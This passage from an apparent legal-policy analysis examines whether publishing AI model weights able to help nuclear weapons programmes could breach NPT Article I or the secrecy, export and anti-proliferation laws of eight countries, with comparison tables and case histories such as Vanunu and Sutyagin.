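The release would be the company's act. Chinese regulators supervise AI companies closely, and Sheehan and Singer report that the government has generally supported open-source models. But the rules of attribution require something like an instruction to publish a particular model, and supervision and encouragement do not amount to that. An accuser might find this requirement unrealistic in a one-party state, where an official's hint can have the force of an order, but would still need evidence of the hint.

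China's draft catalogue could complicate this defence. If open-sourcing a controlled technology required a licence, issuing the licence would be an act of the Chinese state, even though the upload remained the company's act. An automatic licence would record the state's permission for the release, but it could not show that officials had taken care over nuclear risks, because they would have examined very little before granting it.

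Whether the release helped would depend on what the engineers could already get elsewhere. One argument, drawn from Moonshot's policy on hacking, is that a model that does not extend the frontier adds little to what other models already provide. This argument is weaker than it looks for nuclear weapons, because even if a better American model exists, it runs behind a filter on a server that keeps records. A weapons laboratory might get more help from a slightly worse model that it can question in private and retrain on its own documents. The release should therefore be compared with other downloadable models. The first company to publish a model with a given ability may help a great deal, while a company that publishes an equal model a month later gives hardly any help.

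Publication makes Kimi K3.1 Pro available in every non-nuclear-weapon state, but running it takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few hobbyists own that many, but a state weapons laboratory could probably buy or smuggle them.

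There is no public evidence that any weapons programme has used Kimi, DeepSeek or Qwen to make or acquire a weapon. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a copy on a laboratory's own machines sends nothing back to China. Inspectors might still find a copy on a computer, or a defector might describe its use.

The framework shows that Chinese regulators know, in general terms, that AI models could spread nuclear know-how. It refers to extremists and terrorists, and *Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security*, a Tsinghua University report by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), has the same focus. Neither document shows that Beijing knew of a particular state's programme. On the knowledge-based reading of "assist", general awareness of the danger is not enough. Even on the strict reading, China would be responsible only if the release, or an official act that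 contributed to it, counted as the state's own act.

The case would be much stronger if Chinese intelligence learned that a foreign weapons laboratory relied on one company's models, and officials then let that company publish an improved version. The officials could not recall the old weights, but they would know who was likely to use the new ones, and the Export Control Law would give them the power to intervene.

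### Training on American models' answers

The knowledge in a Chinese model may come partly from an American one through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Anthropic made the same accusation about its own models in February 2026 against several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot.

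The Chinese companies have a partial defence, because distillation is common and not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models.

Help with nuclear weapons could in principle pass between models in this way, but probably not much would pass directly. The Chinese developer has little commercial reason to ask the American model about weapon design, and if the model refuses to discuss it, the developer collects refusals. Any answers that get past the filter would be a tiny part of a collection made up mostly of mathematics, coding and office work.

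The indirect route is more plausible. A model trained on millions of good answers to ordinary scientific problems can become better at scientific reasoning in general. A user could then apply that skill to nuclear physics that the Chinese model had learned from public literature. No nuclear secret would pass from the American model to the Chinese one, so a nuclear filter on the American model would have nothing to block. The Chinese model need not learn the American model's refusals either, because the Chinese developer chooses which answers to keep.

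The American origin of the ability would not be a defence for China, because Article I does not require a state to have invented the help it gives. If the Chinese state were responsible for the release, it would be responsible for the whole model.

The United States would be much further from a breach. The first recipient would be a company in China, a nuclear-weapon state, and the assistance clause does not cover help to China. The words "in any way" are broad enough to include help given through an intermediary, so an accuser could try to connect the American model to a laboratory in Pakistan that later downloaded the Chinese one. But the American company would have forbidden the copying, and a breach would require the American government to have known about both the copying and the laboratory.

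The developers' public accusations would make it easier to prove that Washington knew of the copying. It could hardly claim to be unaware that American models may be helping to train Chinese ones, or that Chinese companies publish the results. If such a model turned up in a foreign weapons laboratory and the United States complained, Beijing could quote OpenAI and Anthropic on where the model got its abilities.

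## Secrecy laws and AI in Britain and France

In France, much as in China, officials usually have to classify a fact before it becomes a state secret. Britain has an old statute that comes closer to the American born-secret doctrine. None of the British or French offences discussed here mentions AI, so lawyers would have to apply words written for engineers, spies and smugglers to a company that releases a model. This matters in practice because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Mistral AI, a Paris company, publishes the weights of many of its models.

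### Britain's "unofficial secrets"

Britain's Atomic Energy Act 1946 became law in November of that year, three months after its American namesake. Section 11 makes it a crime to communicate, without the government's consent, information that "to his knowledge describes, represents or illustrates" a nuclear plant, its method of operation or a process inside it. It applies to everyone, including people who have never worked for the government, and covers proposed as well as existing plants. The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence, its directors are also guilty unless they prove that they did not consent and took proper care.

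Ministers meant the section to cover more than the government's own secrets. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1946), the minister of supply, John Wilmot, said the existing Official Secrets Act covered only information from official sources. Anyone who learned about atomic plant in some other way would have been "perfectly free to disclose it wherever he chose". Arthur Palmer, a Labour MP, replied that the new clause therefore covered "unofficial secrets". Wilmot agreed that it "slightly extends the scope".

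Palmer worried about a university physicist who sketches a new design and shows it to a colleague. The sketch would count as "proposed plant", so showing it would be a crime. Wilmot replied that such people should come to him for a licence, which he would grant wherever he could. That is very close to "born secret", since physicists would need official permission to share their own ideas from the start.

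The section has limits that the American doctrine lacks. It covers plant, and Wilmot told MPs that it did not cover basic science. The Act defines plant to include any "machinery, equipment or appliance", so a centrifuge counts. A bomb uses atomic energy and is arguably an appliance, but a criminal court might well refuse to treat it as plant. Repeating information that is already lawfully public is also not an offence.

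The accused must also know what the information describes. Another MP, Edward Shackleton, objected that people could publish what they liked as long as they hid that they knew its significance. Wilmot accepted the risk, because he did not think the government could defend "prosecuting people who have done wrong without knowing it".

This requirement protects most model releases. A developer that publishes weights does not normally know that the model can describe an unpublished centrifuge process. If its own tests have shown that the model can, the developer is much more exposed, though a court would still have to decide whether weights that can produce a description already "describe" anything. (The Act's list of things a person might communicate includes a "model", but Parliament presumably meant the kind made of wood or metal.)

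Wilmot gave another reason for the section that bears directly on Article I. He hoped for an international agreement against atomic weapons, and thought it useless to discuss one unless Britain accepted "the implications of binding law within our own State". Egypt made much the same argument about private companies in 1967. Britain could have given Egypt a better answer than the Americans did, because section 11 already bound private people who had received nothing from the government.

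### Official secrets and American data

The Official Secrets Act 1989 protects information about defence, intelligence and international relations that someone holds as a Crown servant or government contractor. An outsider commits an offence under its main provision only by disclosing information that came from such a person, through a leak or in confidence. The outsider must also have reason to believe that the information is protected and that disclosing it would be damaging.

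A model trained on public papers contains nothing of this kind. If a developer's copy of the internet happened to include a leaked warhead document, the developer would be in a similar position to a newspaper that had received a leak. Oxford University Press explains in notes to a law textbook for journalists that sources are more likely to face prosecution than journalists, partly because a journalist can argue that a disclosure did no damage. An AI company could use the same argument, but it would be unlikely to succeed if the document contained a working warhead design.

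The rules are stricter for an AI company that works for the Ministry of Defence. As a contractor, it commits an offence if it fails to take reasonable care of the protected documents it holds. Accidentally training a commercial model on those documents could be such a failure.

Some of Britain's secret warhead information comes from the United States. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from the weapons work it had joined during the war, and the two governments resumed sharing information under their Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958. In 2024 they amended the agreement to continue indefinitely. Under it, each government promises to give the other's classified information full security protection and not to pass it on without permission.

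Section 3 of the 1989 Act, not the agreement itself, creates the British crime. The section covers confidential information "obtained from a State other than the United Kingdom". Prosecutors must normally prove that a disclosure was damaging, but here the information's confidentiality alone may be enough.

British law therefore protects American Restricted Data because it arrived in confidence, not because of its American classification. The agreement does not bring the born-secret doctrine into British law. If a British company's model works out the same fact from textbooks, nobody has obtained it from the United States, so section 3 does not apply.

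The National Security Act 2023 deals with spying. As it stood in March 2024, section 1 covered information that is restricted to protect Britain's safety or interests, and information that one would reasonably expect to be restricted. This second category could include a weapon design that no official has ever seen. The section applies to everyone, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

Two other conditions make it a poor fit for a model release. The person must act for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to Britain. Under Part 1 of the Act, the person must also be acting for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. A company that releases a model to customers around the world normally meets neither condition. An employee who sent unreleased weights to a foreign weapons programme as a favour could meet all the conditions.

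Section 3 of the same Act is easier to break, because it applies even to people who merely ought to know that their conduct is likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service working against Britain. A company that knew such a service was using its hosted model to break into British computers could be guilty. But a foreign weapons laboratory is not usually an intelligence service, so the section would seldom help prevent proliferation.

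### Helping someone else to build a bomb

Section 47 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 applies whether or not the information involved is secret. It treats a person as taking part in the production of a nuclear weapon if they do any act that "facilitates" someone else's making one, or developing the ability to make or use one. They must know, or have reason to believe, that the act has or will have that effect. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and the section applies to anyone acting in Britain and to British citizens and companies abroad.

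This is the closest British equivalent of Article I's assistance clause, but it binds individuals and companies and covers help to anyone, including a terrorist group. It puts into British law most of what Egypt wanted the treaty to require.

Publishing a model is an act, so section 47 could cover it, but the words "has (or will have)" make the section difficult to apply. A developer that thinks its model might help some weapons programme somewhere does not have reason to believe that it will. If the intelligence services told a company that a foreign weapons laboratory was relying on its hosted model, and the company kept the laboratory's account open, the case against the company would be strong.

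"Reason to believe" is also easier to prove than actual knowledge. If Article I is read to require knowledge for a breach, a British company could therefore commit a crime by doing something that would not breach the article if the British government did it.

A minister may authorise an act that would otherwise break section 47, on whatever terms the minister thinks fit. The power presumably exists so that Britain's own warhead designers can do their jobs legally. If a minister used it to authorise the release of an AI model, other countries would have very good evidence that the government had considered whether the release would help someone build a bomb.

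Section 79 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a British nuclear site or of nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. It could apply to a model that pieced together a plant's weak points, the danger that most worried the Frontier Model Forum's experts. The section has no express exception for public information.

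But recklessness usually means knowingly taking a risk. The forum finds it "inherently difficult to determine" whether advanced AI could substantially increase nuclear risks, so a prosecutor would have trouble showing that a developer had recognised the danger from its own model.

### The strictest British rule

Section 80 allows ministers to ban disclosures about uranium enrichment, and they did so in the Uranium Enrichment Technology (Prohibition on Disclosure) Regulations 2004. The ban covers anyone in Britain, as well as British citizens and companies elsewhere. Breaking it carries up to seven years in prison.

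The regulations cover software only if someone designed or adapted it specifically for use with enrichment equipment or the machines that make, adapt or test such equipment, so they do not cover a general-purpose model. But they also cover information about any design for enrichment equipment, whoever produced the design and whether or not anyone has built it, if the information would help someone to enrich uranium or make the equipment. If a hosted model gave a customer a new and workable centrifuge design, the regulations would cover that answer. Repeating a lawfully published design would be exempt.

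The required state of mind is the unusual part. The regulations ban disclosures that someone makes with the intention of helping, and also reckless ones. A person is reckless in any of these cases:

- They recognise that the disclosure would create a risk of helping someone to enrich uranium.
- They are indifferent to whether it would.
- The risk is obvious and they have given it no thought.

So a developer that never considered enrichment cannot rely on its ignorance if the risk was obvious. A developer that tested its model and found a risk would have to fix the model or apply for authorisation before releasing it, because it has recognised the risk and the regulations make no exception for risks that are small or worth taking. The nuclear regulator can authorise disclosures by people in Great Britain, and the Secretary of State handles other cases.

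It is still hard to prosecute a company under these rules for publishing weights, because the design might not exist until a user asked the model for it. It would be easier to prosecute a company for an answer given by a model it hosts.

### What British officials have said

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has tested them since November 2023 in areas "critical to national security and public safety". The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people as examples. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it likewise mentioned chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones.

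The factsheet's list gives only examples, so the institute may have tested models on nuclear weapons without announcing it. Britain's warhead designers could assess the models' answers, and would have the same reasons for secrecy as the American specialists who tested Claude. As with the NNSA, anything the institute learned would count as the state's knowledge.

No British minister, prosecutor or regulator appears to have explained in public how section 11, section 47 or the enrichment regulations apply to AI models. The nuclear regulator has written about AI, but mainly about its use in nuclear plants.

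### France and its classified information

Article 413-9 of the French penal code defines a national defence secret as a process, object, document, piece of information or computer file that concerns national defence and that officials have classified to restrict access. Officials may also classify something because it could lead to the discovery of a secret, but they must identify it first.

Article 413-10 applies to people who hold a secret because of their work. They face up to seven years in prison for disclosing it, or up to three if they do so through carelessness. Article 413-11 applies to everyone else and carries up to five years for obtaining a secret or making it public. It does not mention carelessness, and French law generally requires intent for an offence this serious unless the statute provides otherwise. An AI company with no government work would therefore commit the offence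 only if it knew that it was dealing with classified information.

The espionage offence in article 411-6 is broader. It punishes anyone who supplies certain information to a foreign power or foreign organisation, or makes it accessible to them. The information need not be classified, as long as using it, disclosing it or bringing it together could harm France's fundamental interests, which include its security and its means of defence. A model can fairly be said to bring together information from scattered papers, and published weights are accessible to every foreign power. But the prosecutor would still have to show that the company knew what its model could reveal, and publishing a general-purpose model in the ordinary course of business would fall well short of showing that.

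**Closed archives.** France comes closest to the American doctrine in its rules on access to public archives. Under article L213-2 of the heritage code, most defence records open to the public after 50 years, and some later. Records never open if releasing them could spread information that makes it possible to design, make, use or locate nuclear weapons. The rule depends on what the information would let a reader do, so a document can stay closed forever even if it was never classified.

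However, the article applies only to public archives. It keeps old design papers out of a developer's training data but does not stop the developer's model from deriving the information in them.

France's law of 14 March 2011 against the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction increased the penalties for illegal dealing in nuclear material, especially where the aim is to help someone get a nuclear weapon. It also addressed proliferation financing and illegal exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The law does not mention AI. If it applies to a model, it most likely does so through export control, which European Union rules now govern.

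Under EU export rules, making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union counts as an export, so uploading weights could qualify. The rules exempt technology in the public domain from the ordinary controls, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does. But French officials can also require a licence for an unlisted dual-use item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. As in China, this power works better for hosted models than for downloadable ones.

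### Mistral and the French authorities

The clearest official text in force in France that links AI models to nuclear weapons is the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that the most capable general-purpose models may pose, including by lowering the barriers to developing weapons. The Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. The preamble does not create a duty by itself, but it makes it hard for a developer to argue that the Act does not cover risks from nuclear weapons.

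In July 2025 Mistral said it would sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act, under which developers must assess the same group of risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. Mistral does not appear to have published any findings about what its models can do for a nuclear weapons programme.

The French government also seems not to have explained publicly how defence secrecy applies to AI models. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security would be a natural body to do so, because it is responsible for the rules on classified information and, with the economy ministry, for the national AI evaluation institute launched in January 2025.

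In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its staff access to Mistral's models. The agreement also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's warheads. This does not mean that Mistral has seen any weapons data. But if the company ever handled classified files under such a contract, the stricter article 413-10 would apply to it, and the French state would have supplied the knowledge that might later appear in a public model.

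### One inferred fact under three legal systems

Suppose a company trains a model only on published papers, and the model works out a fact about warhead design that the American, British and French governments all keep secret. An employee sees the answer during testing and suspects it is right. The company then considers releasing the model.

| Rule | Does it cover the inferred fact? | What must the company know or intend? |
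|---|---|---|
| American Restricted Data | Yes, from the moment the model produces it | Reason to believe that disclosure will harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Atomic Energy Act 1946, section 11 | Only if it describes nuclear plant or a process in it | That it describes such plant |
| Official Secrets Act 1989 | No, because it did not come from an official source | Does not arise |
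| National Security Act 2023, section 1 | Possibly | A purpose it should know is prejudicial to Britain, and a link to a foreign power |
| Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, section 47 | Secrecy is irrelevant | Reason to believe that the release will help someone make a nuclear weapon |
| French penal code, article 413-11 | Arguably, if officials have classified the same fact | Intent, including knowledge that it is classified |
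| French penal code, article 411-6 | Possibly, even if unclassified | Intent to make it accessible to foreigners |

The American company has Restricted Data on its computers even before anyone notices. The British company probably has nothing that the law treats as secret, unless a court accepts that a warhead counts as "plant". The French company may have a classified fact without knowing it, but it commits no offence under article 413-11 as long as it does not know.

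If each company asks a government expert whether the answer is correct, and the expert confirms it in confidence, the company in the United States has reason to believe that disclosure is dangerous, much as The Progressive's editors did after officials warned them in 1979. The company in France knows that the fact is classified, so publishing it would look deliberate. A French court would then have to decide whether a secret that the company found for itself is the same "information" that officials had classified.

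In Britain, the company could commit an offence under the 1989 Act by revealing the expert's confirmation, because it is official information about defence. The Act would not stop the company from publishing the fact itself, which came from the model. To stop the release, the government would have to rely on section 11, or show under section 47 that the release would help someone build a bomb.

If the fact concerned a centrifuge, the British company would be in a much worse position. Section 11 would clearly cover the process once the company knew what it described, and the enrichment regulations would cover any useful information about the design. The law would apply even if the company had not asked an expert, because an obvious risk it had never considered would be enough.

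## Secrecy laws and AI in Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel

Article I binds Russia as one of the five nuclear-weapon states, but not India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the NPT. All four countries punish people who reveal nuclear secrets, but their laws differ on information that a private person or a company's AI model works out without government help.

### What counts as secret in Russia

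Russia's *Law on State Secrets* (1993), as amended to 2007, lists information on the development, technology and manufacture of nuclear munitions and their components as state secrets. President Boris Yeltsin approved a more detailed list in *Russian Presidential Edict No. 1203* (1995), and the official newspaper printed it. A later version of the list covers the design of nuclear warheads, the results of past work on weapons of mass destruction, and advances in atomic science that would make a new level of weapon possible. The defence ministry and Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, control most of this information.

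Information in the published categories becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Government bodies also keep longer lists of their own, which they may classify. A Russian AI company can therefore find out that warhead design is a secret subject, but it may not be able to find out whether a particular calculation is on a list.

Article 10 of the law lets officials classify information owned by a private company or citizen if it falls within the published categories. The state compensates the owner, who signs an agreement not to spread the information. Officials warn owners who refuse to sign that they will be liable if it gets out, and these owners may challenge the decision in court. If a Russian company's model produced new information about warheads, it would become secret only if officials classified it, whereas under the American doctrine it would be secret without such a decision.

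Article 10 exempts foreigners who obtained their information without breaking Russian law, so Russian officials could not use the article to classify information that an American or Chinese model derived abroad.

Russia's criminal code sets the penalties. Article 283 applies to people who reveal secrets entrusted to them or learned through their work or studies. Article 283.1 applies to people who obtain secrets by theft, deception, threats or other illegal means. It is not clear that asking a model a physics question falls under any of these.

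Article 189 is closer to the assistance clause. It punishes exporters who illegally give a foreign organisation technology, scientific information or services that they know could be used to make weapons. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison for weapons of mass destruction. But the article covers only transfers of export-controlled items to foreign recipients, so a company that uploads a general-purpose model for everyone has probably not committed this offence. Knowingly selling a foreign weapons laboratory help with a controlled technology might be an offence under the article.

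Article 275, on treason, is much broader. Since 2012 it has covered "consultative or other" help to a foreign state or organisation in activities against Russia's security, even if the information involved is not secret. It applies only to Russian citizens. Since 2023 the maximum sentence has been life imprisonment.

### Russian prosecutions over open sources

Russian courts have heard two treason cases about nuclear-related information that the accused said was public. Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on the Northern Fleet's nuclear submarines. A court acquitted him in December 1999, partly because the prosecution relied on secret and retroactive rules, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2000.

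Igor Sutyagin, an arms control researcher with no access to classified papers, prepared reports on Russian forces for a British firm that prosecutors called a front for American intelligence. He said he had taken everything from newspapers and other open sources. A jury convicted him in 2004, and the court sentenced him to 15 years. A language model does much the same thing he described when it gathers scattered facts into an answer.

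The more recent cases concern hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound), not nuclear design. In May 2026 a court sentenced Valery Zvegintsev, 82, and his co-author Vladislav Galkin, 71, to twelve and a half years each for treason. Meduza (2026) reports that the exact charges are unknown, but that the case presumably began with an article on gas dynamics in a foreign journal. The state news agency TASS said the journal was Iranian, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Zvegintsev's institute had protested that reviewers always checked his work for classified information.

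ThePrint reports at least ten such cases in a decade. One defendant, Alexander Shiplyuk, who was sentenced to 15 years in prison, said that the information he had shared at a conference in Beijing was already online, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026) traces the series back to the arrest of Vladimir Lapygin in May 2015. He was convicted of giving China a software package, which he said was only a demonstration version. In a wider count, quoted in Memorial's *We Will Imprison This One and Buy That One*, T-invariant found 89 people prosecuted between 2022 and March 2025, 64 of them scientists.

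The trials were largely secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judges thought a published article contained state secrets or relied on other evidence. But a security review before publication evidently gives a scientist little protection. A Russian developer would be unwise to assume it is safe from prosecution just because nobody has yet classified the information its model could work out.

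If TASS's sources were right about the journal, Russia treated an article in an Iranian journal as help to a foreign state. That would also make it harder for Russia to argue under Article I that downloadable weights reach no state in particular.

### Russia's AI law

Russia's first law on large AI models came into force on 1 September 2026. It covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, which includes some that run on a good home computer. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions no rule on state secrets or nuclear information. The Moskva news agency reports that the law lets other federal laws and the president set special rules for defence, state security and efforts to stop the financing of weapons proliferation. The president could therefore restrict what information about nuclear weapons models may output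 without changing the AI law.

The law's testing scheme could still cover state secrets. Developers can apply for "sovereign" or "national" status, which brings state support and perhaps a protected market. In return, the model must comply with Russian legislation, which includes the State Secrets Law, and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". These provisions take effect in March 2027.

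*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that the digital ministry is drafting the test with the FSB (the main security service) and the export control service. Under the proposal, developers would disclose how their filters work and accredited laboratories would try to get past them. The planned benchmark is about values, not weapons. The government had not adopted the rules by early October.

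Anything those laboratories learned about a model's usefulness to a weapons programme would count as the state's knowledge, as with the American tests of Claude.

Whether a company's release of a model can be attributed to the state is a more pressing question in Russia than in the United States, because the Russian state controls Sber, a bank that has published weights of its GigaChat model. State ownership alone would not settle the question, but a government can more easily tell a company what to publish if it controls that company. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that all four leading Russian developers depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill.

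For now, a foreign weapons programme that can download the best Chinese models would have little reason to choose a Russian one. Several Russian models are built on the Chinese model Qwen, and they rank well outside the top ten even on Russian-language tests.

### What binds the states outside the treaty

Article I does not bind India, Pakistan or Israel, but they have duties under Security Council Resolution 1540. The Council adopted the resolution in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose obligations on all UN members.

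The resolution forbids states from supporting non-state actors that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw such attempts and any help with them, and control related materials, equipment and technology, including exports. A non-state actor is a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so the term covers a terrorist group but not a government weapons laboratory.

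Neither Article I nor Resolution 1540 would forbid India from transferring a warhead design to a foreign defence ministry. Article I covers help to states but binds only the five nuclear-weapon states. Resolution 1540 binds all states, but its ban on direct support covers only non-state actors. The general rule on complicity would not apply either, since India never promised not to build nuclear weapons itself.

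The duty to control exports narrows the gap. It applies whoever the customer is, so a private company should need a licence to send controlled technology to a foreign government's bomb programme. But the resolution doesn't expressly forbid the company's government from granting one. Sanctions on North Korea go further, because since 2006 the Council has required every state to prevent its nationals from giving that country technical advice on listed nuclear items. North Korea's own secrecy laws are too obscure to compare with the others.

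The three governments have also made their own promises. In its 2004 report to the committee that monitors the resolution, India said that it "does not support, assist or encourage any State" to develop weapons of mass destruction. The verbs "assist" and "encourage" come from Article I. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held in a case about French statements on nuclear testing that a public declaration can bind a state if the state intended to bind itself. A description of policy in a compliance report is weaker evidence of that intention, and India has always refused to accept obligations from treaties it has not signed.

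Resolution 1540 does not mention AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (Nilsson 2025) discusses AI alongside the resolution and the treaties on nuclear security, but it is about protecting civilian plants and material, for example from thieves who might use AI to estimate how long guards would take to respond. Whether states must control a model's weights under the resolution depends largely on their control lists, as in the United States.

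### India's new nuclear law

India replaced its Atomic Energy Act of 1962 in December 2025, when the president approved the SHANTI Bill, as News On AIR's *President Droupadi Murmu grants assent to SHANTI Bill* (2025) reports. The main change is that private companies may now build and run nuclear plants, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India*. More people outside the government will therefore hold sensitive nuclear information.

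Section 39 lets the central government declare information "restricted". The Indian Express (2025) quotes the categories, which include the "theory, design, siting, construction and operation" of reactors and of plants that separate isotopes, such as enrichment plants. No one may disclose, obtain or try to obtain restricted information. The government may also ban its publication "in any form whatsoever", according to Counterview (2025).

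The quoted categories do not name weapons, but Hindustan Times (2025) reports that the section also covers information "detrimental to national security or public interest", which could easily include a bomb design.

Section 39 could come close to the born-secret doctrine, depending on how the government uses it. If officials restrict a particular file, the rule works much like French classification. If they restrict a whole subject, such as the design of enrichment plants, an answer that a model derives from textbooks could be restricted as soon as the model gives it. The ban on trying to obtain information would then apply to both the user who asked and the company that answered. Indian critics have raised other concerns, mainly that the section overrides the country's freedom of information law and does not allow the argument that disclosure is in the public interest.

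India also has a 2005 Act on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, which bans people from exporting technology they know is intended for a nuclear weapon, whether the buyer is a government or a terrorist group. Its definition of technology includes information "embodied in software", so the Act suits AI better than many laws of its age. However, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, it excludes information in the public domain, so an Indian company could argue that published weights are exempt.

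A private Indian company may therefore commit a crime by helping a foreign state's bomb programme, even though Article I would not forbid the Indian government from giving the same help.

The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are not binding. Neither they nor any published ruling appears to explain how section 39 or the 2005 Act applies to AI models.

### Pakistan after the Khan network

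Pakistan passed its export law after nuclear information had left the country. In February 2004 A. Q. Khan, whose laboratory had received the Chinese ring magnets, confessed on television to passing on nuclear technology. His network had supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya. Libya also received a warhead design that appeared to have come originally from China. The Pakistani government said that Khan had acted without its authority, and pardoned him.

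If Khan made the sales without official authorisation, as the government said, he was a non-state actor under Resolution 1540, and Pakistan would now have to use export controls to stop someone like him. If officials had authorised the sales, he would have been acting for the state, and the resolution's ban on supporting non-state actors would not have covered deliveries to the Libyan government.

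Pakistan's parliament passed the Export Control Act in September 2004. The act covers goods, technologies, materials and equipment related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and it applies to people in Pakistan and to Pakistani citizens abroad. Exporters who know or suspect that an item is meant for such a weapon have to notify the authorities, even if the item is not on the control list. Violators face up to 14 years in prison. Suspicion is a low threshold, so a Pakistani company that hosted a model would have to report even modest signs that a customer was building a bomb.

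India and Pakistan both still use versions of the Official Secrets Act 1923, which they inherited from British rule. Most prosecutions concern official documents, but section 3 also makes it an offence to collect or communicate any information that might be useful to an enemy, whatever its source, if done for a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the State".

That wording could cover a weapon design that a private person worked out with an AI model. An ordinary commercial release would lack the hostile purpose, as it would under Britain's National Security Act. Pakistan widened its version in 2023 to cover electronic material, although the president at the time publicly denied signing the amendment. Pakistan adopted a national AI policy in 2025, but no official there appears to have explained how either secrecy law applies to AI models.

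### Israel and the Vanunu case

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so its secrecy rules protect the existence of the arsenal as well as the designs. The rules rest partly on emergency regulations that Britain issued in 1945, when it governed Palestine. They let a military censor ban publication of anything that would harm the country's defence, whether or not the author had official sources. In 1989 the Supreme Court limited this power to cases where publication would almost certainly cause real harm to state security.

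In the 1990s, the Israeli censor banned a history of the country's nuclear programme that the historian Avner Cohen had written using archives and interviews. Cohen later published a book on the subject in the United States. Israeli journalists usually avoid censorship by attributing statements about the country's nuclear weapons to foreign reports.

Prepublication censorship works poorly for AI models. A newspaper can submit an article to the censor before printing it, but a chatbot generates its answer only when a user asks. Israel's censor also has no power over a model hosted in California, though it would have more influence over an Israeli developer such as AI21 Labs, which has published the weights of some of its models.

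Israel's criminal law covers more than its censorship does. Section 113 of the Penal Law of 1977 makes it a serious crime to pass on, collect, prepare or keep secret information without authority. Information is secret if state security requires secrecy, even if no official has classified or seen it. On its wording alone, this is the closest equivalent to the born-secret doctrine outside the United States. An Israeli who used an AI model to work out a weapon design could be preparing secret information, though a court might hesitate to apply the section to textbook physics.

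Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear centre, gave his account and photographs of the plant to the Sunday Times of London, which published them in October 1986. By then, Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. A court in Jerusalem convicted him of treason and aggravated espionage in 1988 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He has faced restrictions on travel and contact with foreigners since his release in 2004.

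Part of the case was about what counts as helping an enemy. Under Section 99 of the Penal Law, assistance includes passing on information while knowing that it "may" reach the enemy. Vanunu said he wanted to inform the public, but the Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 1990. It treated his knowledge that the information was practically certain to help an enemy as equivalent to intending to help.

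Publication in a newspaper could therefore count as assistance to a state that the author never contacted. Article I contains no such definition, and an Israeli judgment cannot add one to the treaty, but the court's reasoning resembles the knowledge-based reading of "assist". That reasoning would not cover most AI developers because, unlike Vanunu, they seldom know exactly what they are revealing.

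No Israeli court, censor or ministry appears to have published a ruling or guidance on nuclear secrecy and AI models.

### Eight countries compared

The last column of the table covers only official texts that connect AI with nuclear weapons or state secrets. The American Atomic Energy Act does not mention AI, but the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 qualifies because it calls for officials to evaluate advanced models for nuclear and other risks.

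| State | Bound by Article I? | Does secrecy law cover privately derived information? | Does an official text name AI in this connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, from the moment it exists | Yes, the AI Action Plan |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Partly, mainly for nuclear plant and enrichment | None known |
| France | Yes | Arguably, if officials have classified the same fact | Yes, the preamble to the EU's AI Act |
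| China | Yes | Usually not, until officials classify it | Yes, the 2025 safety framework, which is guidance |
| Russia | Yes | Only once officials classify it, though treason law is broader | Only in the 2026 AI law's clause on defence and security |
| India | No | Yes, if the government has restricted the subject | None known |
| Pakistan | No | Possibly, if the person has a purpose hostile to the state | None known |
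| Israel | No | Yes, if state security requires secrecy | None known |
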